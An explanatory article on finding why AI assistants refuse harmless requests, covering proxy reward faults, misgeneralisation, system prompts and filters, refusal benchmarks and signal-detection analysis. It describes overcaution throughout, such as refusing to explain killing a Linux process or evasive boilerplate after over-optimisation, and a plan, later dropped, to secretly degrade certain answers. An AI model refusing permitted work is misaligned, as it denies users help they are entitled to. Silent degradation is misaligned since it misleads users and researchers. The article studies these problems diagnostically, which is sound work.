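# Over-refusal and proxy misalignment: how to find out why an assistant refuses harmless requests

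## What separates over-refusal from proxy misalignment?

Over-refusal occurs when an AI assistant declines a request that its developer wants it to answer. The stock example comes from Linux, where to "kill" a process means to stop a running program, using a command also named kill. Some early chat assistants treated questions about this as questions about violence. Lambert reproduces a typical reply in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models with human feedback. The assistant would not explain how to harm Linux processes "or any other living being", but two paragraphs later it listed kill among the tools worth trying. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model of late 2023, apologised in much the same way to a user who wanted to stop every Python process on a server. The question is still used as a test case. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) analyses how the form of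 the refusals in a model's safety examples affects what the model later refuses, and in one of its conditions the reply to the question was only "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request".

Over-refusal is a symptom, and proxy misalignment is one possible cause of it. Developers cannot train a model directly on their intended objective, which is what they have said they want the assistant to do. They train it on a score that stands in for that objective, called the proxy reward. If the score rewards responses for sounding like refusals instead of for avoiding harm, a model that earns high scores will refuse harmless requests. The same refusals could also come from a score that measures the right things but gives too much weight to danger, from faulty learning on a sound score, or from a filter that blocked the message before it reached the model. Each cause needs a different repair,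 though the refusals may look identical.

### From human judgments to a policy

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no settled tendency to help or refuse. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further stages of training, together called fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write or select good responses to sample requests, including refusals of dangerous ones, and training adjusts the model to imitate them. This stage can produce over-refusal without a reward model. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama 2 with ordinary instruction tuning refused the question about killing a Python process, saying it could not assist with "illegal or harmful activities". The experimenters then added examples in which the response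 first reflects on what the request is asking for. With a reflection ratio of one half, the model gave a vague warning against killing processes, and with a ratio of one, it named the command. That tuning used no reward model, so a faulty reward cannot explain every refusal of this kind.

The next stage needs preference data. A labeller reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The labellers are often few: OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which acknowledges that their beliefs and backgrounds may affect some of the judgments. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. It gives each response z to a request x a single number r(x, z), and the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two numbers into a probability:

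P(labeller prefers z₁ to z₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, z₁) − r(x, z₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as z₁ increases relative to the other score. Each comparison records which response labellers preferred, but not why. If they chose a refusal because it kept someone from harm, and that refusal also began with an apology, the data contain both features and the reward model may base its score on either.

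Instructions to labellers matter for the same reason. OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of request, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that undesired behaviour remained where the instructions were underspecified. An early version of GPT-4 also hedged too much and refused innocuous requests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) write that without precise instructions to labellers, safety data can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. A language model can also do the labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) combined 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness with 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness from a language model, which chose between responses according to short written principles.

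Reinforcement learning comes last. The model, now seen as a policy (a rule that turns requests into responses), writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

average r(x, z) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy under training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to responses have moved from those of π₀, and is zero if they haven't changed. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to π₀, even when moving further away would raise the score.

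### Three kinds of reward fault

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the ways a proxy reward can differ from the true one into misweighting, ontological misspecification and scope misspecification. Its simulations cover traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. None involves chatbots, but the traffic example applies well to them.

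A misweighted reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. If a city wants short commutes and little hard acceleration, because hard acceleration burns fuel, a misweighted reward might measure both but count acceleration too little. For an assistant, the corresponding fault is a reward that measures helpfulness and harm but counts harm too much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports something close to this. It concludes that some of the policies trained had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which should make an assistant very hard to provoke into harmful output but not very useful. The share of helpfulness prompts in training acted as a weight, and increasing it partly resolved the problem.

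In an ontological misspecification, the reward uses the wrong measure for the right concept. The city might define congestion as long average commutes or as low average speed. These measures differ where cars merge onto a highway, since a policy rewarded for average speed can keep highway traffic moving by holding a merging car on the ramp indefinitely, so that its passenger never arrives. The equivalent in an assistant is a reward that scores refusal wording instead of harm avoided. Bai and colleagues traced the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier assistant to a fault of this sort. Crowdworkers had to choose the more harmless of two responses, and a canned "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a response can be. The comparisons therefore probably favoured evasion, and the reward model learned to favour it too. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after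 one objectionable message it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation, whatever the user asked next.

Scope misspecification arises when the proxy measures the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that measures traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. In refusal training, the gap is between plainly dangerous requests and plainly ordinary ones, and it includes requests like "kill a process". A reward model will score such a request even if no labeller has judged one like it. OpenAI widened the scope for GPT-4 by using a classifier to give extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe.

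A missing region of this kind can cause refusals in two ways, which the later tests have to tell apart. The reward model may extrapolate badly and score refusals above answers on borderline requests, so that the training signal is wrong there. Or borderline requests may never have come up in training, and the policy wrongly extended a signal that was correct wherever it was applied.

Pan and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that a policy scores low on the true reward, whichever of the three faults caused it. Here, "misaligned proxy" has the narrower meaning of a reward that measures something other than the intended considerations. A misweighted reward, by contrast, measures the intended considerations in the wrong proportions.

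### A true component and a spurious one

A misweighted reward and a misaligned proxy are both imperfect proxies for the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks responses. On the Linux question, the intended objective ranks an answer above a refusal. Either kind of proxy can reverse that order, so you can't tell from the refusal alone which one caused it.

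An equation from Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes the difference precise:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

The proxy reward, r, has a true component, q, and a spurious component, s. The true component is how acceptable the response really is. The spurious component is some feature, such as an apologetic opening, that earned reward in the preference data but has no intrinsic connection with acceptability. The share of the reward that tracks q is α, a number between 0 and 1, so s drops out when α = 1. Gans also treats rewards as weighted sums of criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Combining the two ideas, we can call a reward misweighted if α = 1 but the weights inside q are wrong, and a misaligned proxy if α is below 1, whatever the weights.

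An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for repair. Let q give harmlessness a weight of w and helpfulness a weight of 1 − w. Answering the Linux question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, since a careless user could lose data. Refusing it scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Suppose the assistant also gets a request for help with a fraud, worded without any trigger word (a word that sounds dangerous, like "kill"). Helping with the fraud scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and refusing scores 0 and 1.

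With α = 1 and w = 0.95, answering the Linux question scores 0.905 and refusing it scores 0.95, so the reward favours over-refusal. Lowering w to between 0.5 and about 0.91 fixes this, because the reward then favours answering the Linux question and refusing the fraud request.

Now suppose α is 0.6, and s equals 1 when the response refuses a request containing a trigger word and 0 otherwise. At w = 0.7, which was a sensible weight in the previous case, the Linux answer scores 0.56 and the refusal scores 0.82. The developer would have to lower w below about 0.30 for the Linux answer to score higher, but the reward favours helping with the fraud whenever w is below 0.5, so no weight handles both requests correctly. Changing the weights can therefore fix a misweighted reward but not a misaligned proxy, because it doesn't change s.

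A faulty reward can sometimes still produce the right results. If s had rewarded refusal wording equally on every request, a weight between roughly 0.17 and 0.30 would have given the right result in both cases, because one error would have cancelled the other. The reward would still have favoured a stock refusal of the fraud request over an equally firm one that explained the objection, but counting refusals would not have revealed this fault.

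The developer can't raise α directly, because a reward model returns a single number rather than separate values for q and s. Raising α means changing the comparisons, the instructions behind them, or what earns the score.

An assistant can have both faults at once, as Anthropic's early assistant probably did. The researchers first attributed its refusals to too much optimisation for harmlessness, and some months later to crowdworkers who rewarded evasion. The two explanations are compatible. A larger share of helpfulness prompts would have reduced the refusals under either, which may be why the earlier remedy worked only in part.

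The damage done by a fault in the reward depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how far training pushes the policy towards a higher score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which in its popular version says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gans shows that, under the drift penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by exp(r/λ), then rescales. In the example with α = 0.6 and w = 0.7, the refusal's reward is 0.262 higher than the Linux answer's. If the starting model refuses one time in ten, the trained policy refuses about 13 per cent of the time at λ = 1, 60 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 95 per cent at λ = 0.05.

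Bai and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own models, which after too much training added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. But harder training also amplifies the effects of a misweighted reward, so a rise in refusals points to some fault in the reward without showing which one.

### When the reward is not at fault

Misgeneralisation occurs when the training signal was correct on the training cases but the policy still learned the wrong rule from it. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, but diagnosis requires distinguishing them. Misgeneralisation belongs with what Lambert calls overfitting, where the metric is fine but the learning fails to carry over to new examples, rather than with over-optimisation, where the model improves on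 a metric that was never quite right.

The Linux refusal could well be of this kind. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe contrasts, so that "kill a Python process" is matched with "kill a person". From the pattern of failures they inferred "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. They conjectured that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training. Even if every label in such a data set were right, a policy that refuses on the word "kill" would do as well on it as one that refuses on the intent to injure. The difference would show only when someone made a harmless request containing the word, as a system administrator might. Röttger and colleagues could not check their conjecture because Meta had not published the data. The word pattern also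 wouldn't show whether the policy or the reward was at fault, because a reward model can learn the same shortcut and pass it on to a policy that learns its scores correctly.

Refusals can also have causes outside the trained model. Many assistants run with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message, and many sit behind a separate safety filter that intercepts requests or responses. Lambert says that both the Linux and the Claude 2.1 refusals reflect such deployment settings as well as training. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, full refusals of their safe questions fell from 38 per cent to 14 per cent. The remaining refusals need some other explanation, and an assistant may well have several of these faults at once. The predictions below are for each explanation acting alone.

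| Explanation | Where the fault lies | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighted reward | The score measures the right considerations in the wrong proportions | Over-refusal falls when harm counts for less, and some new weighting handles harmless and harmful requests acceptably |
| Misaligned proxy | The score measures something else, such as refusal wording | The reward model prefers stock refusals to equally harmless alternatives; new weights leave that preference in place |
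| Misgeneralisation | The policy learned the wrong rule from a correct signal | The reward model scores answers to harmless requests above refusals, yet the policy refuses; correctly labelled borderline examples help |
| Cause outside the model | A system prompt or filter | Over-refusal disappears when the operator removes the prompt or filter and leaves the model unchanged |

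## Are the refusals errors, and does the trained model produce them?

Before testing the reward, a developer should compare the refusals with the intended objective and find out which part of the system produced them. Otherwise, the developer could spend weeks retraining a reward model and then discover that its own guidelines called for the refusals, or that a filter had stopped the requests before the model read them.

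### What the published specifications ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should follow instructions from users and developers unless they fall into specific categories that require refusal or "safe completion", a reply that gives whatever help is safe. A refusal is therefore unnecessary if no listed category covers the request, and a reviewer can in principle check this against the list. For example, no plausible category covers stopping a program on one's own computer.

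Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on weighing potential harms against the benefits of acting. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". An undated copy of the text on an unofficial site is more specific about refusals. There Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. The benefits it wants Claude to weigh may be educational, creative, economic or emotional. A reviewer applying this text has no list to consult and must judge whether the potential harm justified the refusal.

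The constitution calls for weighing considerations but doesn't assign them numerical weights. In the earlier worked example, the reward favours refusing the Linux question only if harmlessness has a weight above about 0.91. A weight that high is hard to reconcile with a text that treats over-caution and harm as equally real risks, so that refusal is an error on any fair reading. In less clear cases, one fair reading may favour answering and another refusing. The refusal is then neither right nor wrong, and testing the reward can't show that it is a mistake.

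More detailed rules can narrow this gap. Anthropic describes supplementary guidelines on topics such as medical advice and cybersecurity, where a defender's question can read like an attacker's. It wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. A refusal that looks wrong under the constitution alone may therefore follow a guideline, so the reviewer needs to check both.

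OpenAI's Model Spec now relies more on judgment. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values frequently conflict, and that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach nothing about difficult cases. If he is right, the examples won't help a reviewer with the borderline requests that matter most here.

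Some of the revised text does settle cases, however. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, the model may warn a user that they might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made. Refusing to send the email on those grounds looks like an error. In another example, a user tells the model to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad thai, but an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI marks the reply that stops to ask about the allergy as good and the reply that simply places the order as bad, whereas a grader that checked only for compliance would do the reverse.

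Whether a refusal is an error also depends on which version of the specification is used to judge it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. The September 2025 revision changed the preferred style of refusal to safe completion, so a flat refusal could have complied with the specification before then and departed from it afterwards. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 revision. To decide whether the behaviour should change, the developer should use the current version. To decide whether training went wrong, it should use the version in force when it collected the training data. If a refusal fits the old text but not the new one, the reward may have correctly represented an objective that has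 since changed.

Reviewers can count refusals separately when the specification doesn't settle whether they are correct. Suppose they examine 100 refusals and find 60 that contradict the specification, 15 that it requires and 25 that it leaves undecided. Between 60 and 85 of the 100 are then over-refusals, depending on how the developer resolves the 25. A single figure would hide that decision, and training on the labels behind it would teach the model an answer that the developer hadn't chosen.

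### Measuring over-refusal

Reviewing real refusals by hand is slow, so researchers mostly use fixed sets of test prompts. XSTest's unsafe questions are as important as its safe ones, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are meant to be harmless. Its size allows more precise measurements, but language models generated the prompts, so each one received less individual attention than the questions in XSTest.

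In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used both benchmarks, along with ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, and BOLD, a set of mostly benign prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Another language model graded each of the more than 7.1 million replies as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that it answers with unsafe content.

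| Model | OR-Bench: over-refusal | OR-Bench: harmful compliance | XSTest: over-refusal, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 0.67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.00% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.56% |
| Teuken 7B | 4.62% | 8.95% | 11.11% |

Across the models, the two failure rates on OR-Bench were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). Airavata, a model for Indian users, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe content in response to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both counts. Al Hasan and Biswas go somewhat too far in concluding that the failures are independent and don't trade off predictably. With only 21 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Comparing models also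 can't show what would happen if a developer made one of them refuse less often. The results give firmer support to the conclusion that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

The choice of benchmark can change the diagnosis. Airavata has the highest over-refusal rate in the audit on OR-Bench. On XSTest, Teuken has the highest rate, and Airavata refuses less than Llama 3 8B. A developer who used only XSTest would have seen little sign of Airavata's over-refusal. XSTest is also small, so its estimates are less precise. The audit's 95 per cent interval for Llama 3 8B is ±2.49 percentage points on XSTest and ±0.22 on OR-Bench.

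The audit may also have calculated its XSTest percentages from the wrong total. Every percentage is a whole multiple of 1/450, and the full suite has 450 questions, safe and unsafe together. Only the 250 safe questions can produce an over-refusal, and no count out of 250 gives Llama 3 8B's reported 4.22 per cent. If the audit divided by 450, Llama 3 8B refused 19 safe questions, which is 7.6 per cent of them, and Teuken's rate would rise to 20 per cent. The ranking of models on XSTest would stay the same, but anyone comparing these figures with another study's would need to recalculate them first.

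Some of the worst failures don't show up in average refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61 per cent of benign ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.32 per cent of those that referred to Jewish people. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, replied that it would not say anything that might seem discriminatory. The group's name seems to have triggered this refusal, much as the word "kill" did in the Linux question.

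A developer should test the exact version that users complained about, because over-refusal can vary within a model family. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.12 per cent in Llama 3 8B to 3.67 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and it was 0.26 per cent in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. These results suggest that they are wrong to argue that refusal behaviour is stable within a family and that one version is reasonably representative of the rest. The audit also does not show how often the leading assistants of late 2026 refuse, because it leaves out proprietary systems and its open models are now old.

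### Partial refusals and grading errors

All these rates depend on what counts as a refusal. A full refusal gives no help, while a partial refusal gives only some help, or helps after objecting. The early assistant that objected to the Linux question but still named the command refused only partially. The audit had no label for partial refusals, so its grader had to choose between refusal, which included evasion, and compliance, which included safely correcting a harmful premise.

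To test how much the choice of grader affected the results, Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different families, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, grade the same replies. Their grades agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 between their rates and a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, of 0.847. On harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.356. Llama 3.1 8B's rate, for example, was 0.11 per cent with one grader and 1.12 per cent with the other. The disagreements clustered on replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start. A developer who retrains a model to refuse less may therefore get a fairly accurate measure of the gain in helpfulness but a poor one of the loss in safety.

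Two graders can agree closely and still be wrong, since both could make the same mistake. One of the two researchers inspected 50 XSTest replies, which the audit describes as cases of disagreement, and agreed with the Llama grader on 47 and the Qwen grader on 41. Those counts can't come from 50 disagreements, because a human label can match at most one of two conflicting grades. The sample probably included many replies on which the graders agreed. The check was also small and done by one person who knew the project.

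Many studies use a simpler method and search for stock phrases. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with words such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "it's impossible", or with "no" followed by a comma or full stop. But some of their prompts asked whether a person of a given background would classify something in a certain way, and "No," is a natural start to an answer. They did not check the labels by hand. They expected the true refusal rates to be marginally higher than the reported ones because the list could miss unusual refusals, but counting ordinary "no" answers as refusals would inflate the reported rates.

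String matching also doesn't distinguish between reasons for declining. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe replies that object to the content, ask for more context, or say that the model, as an AI, has no personal opinions. Only objections to the content clearly come from safety training. A developer who treated the whole count as over-refusal could look for a fault in the harmlessness reward when the model had only lacked information.

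### When a filter intervenes

Even a correctly graded refusal may not come from the model under investigation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict safety filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked "What is protein?" the day after the announcement, the question set off the filters and the system downgraded him to a less capable model. Within days the same question got a normal response.

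The strictness was deliberate. Fable 5 is based on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April because of its skill at hacking, and Fable 5 would have the same hacking capabilities without the safeguards. Anthropic said it was working to reduce such false alarms. The protein question is evidence about the filter's threshold, not about how Fable 5's reward scored basic biology. Retraining the model would have left the filter in place. The quick change also fits an adjusted filter better than a retrained model, though one question asked twice can't prove it.

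A downgrade isn't quite a refusal, because the weaker model may still answer well. But a benchmark run through the public product would count the weaker model's replies, including any refusals, as Fable 5's. An evaluator therefore needs to record which model produced each reply.

Anthropic's original plan for another group of requests would have made that impossible. It intended to degrade, without telling the user, its responses to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. An outside researcher who received a poor answer could not have told whether Fable 5 was incapable, unwilling or deliberately degraded. Critics objected that the secrecy would undermine academic benchmarking, among other things. The day after the announcement, Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

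### Same request, same weights

To find out whether the trained model itself refuses, the developer sends the same request to the same weights, first through the deployed system, then with the filter turned off, and then with the system prompt also removed or replaced with a neutral one. Random sampling can make a model refuse on one attempt and answer on the next, so each condition needs either repeated runs or a setting that always selects the most probable next word. The developer should also inspect the complete text that reaches the model, since some chat templates insert a default system prompt even when the operator has supplied none.

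Suppose that a deployed assistant fails on 35 of 100 harmless requests. The filter blocks 20 of them, and the model refuses 15 of the 80 that get through. With the filter off, the model sees all 100 and refuses 23, because it would have refused 8 of the blocked requests anyway. With the system prompt removed as well, it refuses only 9. The filter log alone is misleading because it shows 20 blocked requests, but turning the filter off reduces the failures by only 12. The 9 requests that the model still refuses without the filter or system prompt are the best place to start looking for a fault in training.

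The 14 refusals that disappeared when the system prompt was removed are harder to classify. A filter can block a request without involving the model, but a prompt works through the model, which learned in training how to respond to instructions. An operator whose prompt tells the assistant to discuss only cooking gets the refusals it asked for. If a prompt merely asks the assistant to be careful and it then refuses the Linux question, the developer should rewrite the prompt, but the model's reaction may still be a fault of training. A system prompt may make the model more likely to refuse overall, change how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or both.

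Outsiders can run the whole comparison on open-weight models. With a hosted assistant, they can usually vary only their own messages, and the developer has to do the rest. Varying the message can still reveal a good deal, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues showed with 16 open-weight models. They asked each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. Most prompts asked the model to judge as one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim person, a woman or an able-bodied person, and the prompts rotated through nine wordings. The researchers always selected the most probable output, so random sampling could not explain the differences.

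Averaged across models, the refusal rate was 1.37 per cent for the sentence task, 5.64 per cent for politeness and 14.68 per cent for offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18 per cent of prompts with a persona and almost none without one. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17.27 per cent with a persona and none without. Llama 2 13B refused 87.36 per cent with a persona and still refused about 75 per cent without. The persona must therefore be part of the explanation for Gemma's and Qwen's refusals, while Llama 2 mostly refused the task itself.

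The study ranks the choice of model as the strongest influence on refusal, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. But a ranking averaged over 16 models, several of which hardly ever refuse, can hide large effects in a single model. When the prompt left the form of the answer open, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 51.98 per cent of offensiveness prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65 per cent. These open prompts made up about a third of the total and accounted for practically all of both models' refusals. When told to answer only with the label, the models almost never refused. Part of that difference could be a grading error, since answers that began with "No," may have been counted as refusals, and a model that may give only a label can't begin that way.

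These refusals may not all have been mistakes. Across all tasks, the models refused 14.67 per cent of prompts with a Black persona and 4.24 per cent of those with an able-bodied persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues call the refusals false and take the gap as a sign of bias in safety training. The gap is a good reason to suspect bias, but a developer might reasonably want its assistant to decline to guess what a Black person would find offensive. If so, it should want the assistant to decline for a White or an able-bodied person too, and the fault would be the uneven treatment. In that case, lowering the refusal rate for every persona would remove the gap by making the model give guesses its developer didn't want.

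## Is the refusal threshold too low, or does the model fail to tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

Two assistants may refuse the same number of harmless requests for different reasons. One may classify the Linux question as probably harmless but refuse it anyway, because it refuses at the slightest chance of harm. The other may not distinguish the question from a threat at all. The developer can raise the first assistant's refusal threshold and lose little safety, but the same change to the second would let many harmful requests through.

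### How likely must harm be before refusing is right?

Suppose that answering a request is worth b if the request is harmless and costs k if it is harmful, and that refusing is worth nothing either way. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the average value of answering is

(1 − p)b − pk

In expected value theory, which Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, combine with the study of perception, the best option is the one with the highest average payoff. The assistant should therefore refuse whenever answering has a negative average value, which happens when

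p > b / (b + k)

With b = 1 and k = 9, refusing is best once the probability of harm exceeds 10 per cent. Raising k to 99 lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. It is then best to refuse every request with a probability of harm between 1 and 10 per cent, even though those probabilities have not changed.

The weights in the earlier Linux example follow the same rule. Answering a harmless request there gained 1 − w in helpfulness, so b = 1 − w. Answering a harmful one gained the same amount but lost w in harmlessness, a net loss of k = 2w − 1, so the threshold is (1 − w)/w. If we read the Linux answer's harmlessness score of 0.9 as a 10 per cent chance of harm, refusal wins once w exceeds about 0.91, as before. Raising w lowers the threshold, so overweighting harm is the same as setting the refusal threshold too low.

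### Separating discriminability from readiness to refuse

A developer can't read p directly from a trained model, so they have to infer the model's threshold from what it refuses. They can do this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people perceive a difference from how readily they report one. Lynn and colleagues give the example of judging whether a scowl means anger or concentration. Someone who calls every scowl angry will identify all the angry people, even if they can't tell the two expressions apart.

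In this analysis of refusals, harmful requests are the signal. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and answering it is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and answering it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests it refuses.

The theory treats each request as having some amount of apparent danger, and the model as refusing when that amount passes a fixed point, the criterion. In the standard version, apparent danger follows a bell curve among harmless requests and another bell curve, equally wide but centred higher, among harmful ones. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the centre of such a curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Two formulas then describe the model:

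d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The refusal criterion, c, is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. When c is negative, the threshold is on the harmless side of the midpoint. The lower c is, the more readily the model refuses.

Consider two invented models that each refuse 30 per cent of harmless requests:

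| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 30% | 30% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 80% |
| d′ | 2.58 | 1.37 |
| c | −0.76 | −0.16 |
| Harmful requests refused once false refusals fall to 10% and d′ stays the same | 90% | 53% |

Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful. Among 10,000 requests, cutting false refusals from 30 to 10 per cent makes each model answer 1,980 more harmless requests. Model A also gives about 8 more harmful answers, and Model B about 27. The change is worth making for Model A unless a harmful answer does more than about 250 times as much harm as a harmless answer does good. For Model B, the limit is about 75 times.

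The best criterion depends on discriminability as well as on the costs. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, it lies at

c = ln[(1 − π)b / (πk)] / d′

With π = 1 per cent, b = 1 and k = 99, the best c is 0 for both models. At that setting, Model A would refuse about 10 per cent of harmless requests and Model B about 25 per cent. Model B actually refuses 30 per cent, which is not much more than it would with correct weights. Reweighting the reward would therefore help little, and a developer should instead improve Model B's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

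Comparing c across models can also mislead, as these two models show. They refuse the same share of harmless requests, but Model A has a much lower c because its harmful requests lie further from the harmless ones, which shifts the midpoint. Comparisons are safer between versions of one model, or between models with similar d′.

Both problems seem to occur in the models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited. Llama 3 8B's results suggest a low refusal threshold, while Airavata's suggest that it has trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The audit doesn't allow an exact calculation, because its harmful compliance rate doesn't show how many toxic prompts a model refused.

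### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt that changes the refusal rate may change d′, c or both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the two separately in 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. Vague prompts only named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit prompts stated when it applied, and the most detailed prompts added what to do in uncertain cases.

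Ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests under every prompt. The 250 harmless requests came from XSTest, and the 600 harmful ones came from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth then calculated how much of the variation in d′ and c each factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained. These are the results for all 13 models:

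| Factor | Share of variation in d′ | Share of variation in c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Prompt family | 8.0% | 28.6% |
| Prompt clarity | 1.4% (not significant) | 18.8% |

Average c was lowest, at 0.302, under prompts that put refusal first and highest, at 0.553, under prompts that put answering first. c was lower under the refusal-first prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average, changing from an answering prompt to a refusing one would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74 to 81 per cent and refusals of harmless requests from about 4 to 7 per cent. More detailed prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, lowering c from 0.506 under vague prompts to 0.363 under the most detailed ones, although some of the detailed prompts warned against unnecessary refusals.

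The percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast between d′ and c. Average d′ was 2.46 under answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence, a gap of 0.21. The gap in c between answering and refusing prompts was 0.25. A fall of 0.25 in c raises both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, whereas a rise of 0.21 in d′ needs a change of only about 0.1 in each, so by this measure the effect on c was two to three times as large. Rewriting a system prompt can therefore correct a misplaced threshold, but it is unlikely to help much if the model confuses harmless requests with harmful ones.

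The d′ in this experiment is calculated from refusals alone. If a model responded to a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative, the analysis counted a miss, just as if the model had given dangerous instructions. A model trained to prefer safe completions could therefore distinguish requests very well and still get a low d′. The grading also adds some error. Llama 3.1 8B labelled the responses without seeing the requests. When one person labelled 105 of the responses, Llama agreed on 18 of the 21 that the person called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help. It labelled six of those 27 as refusals.

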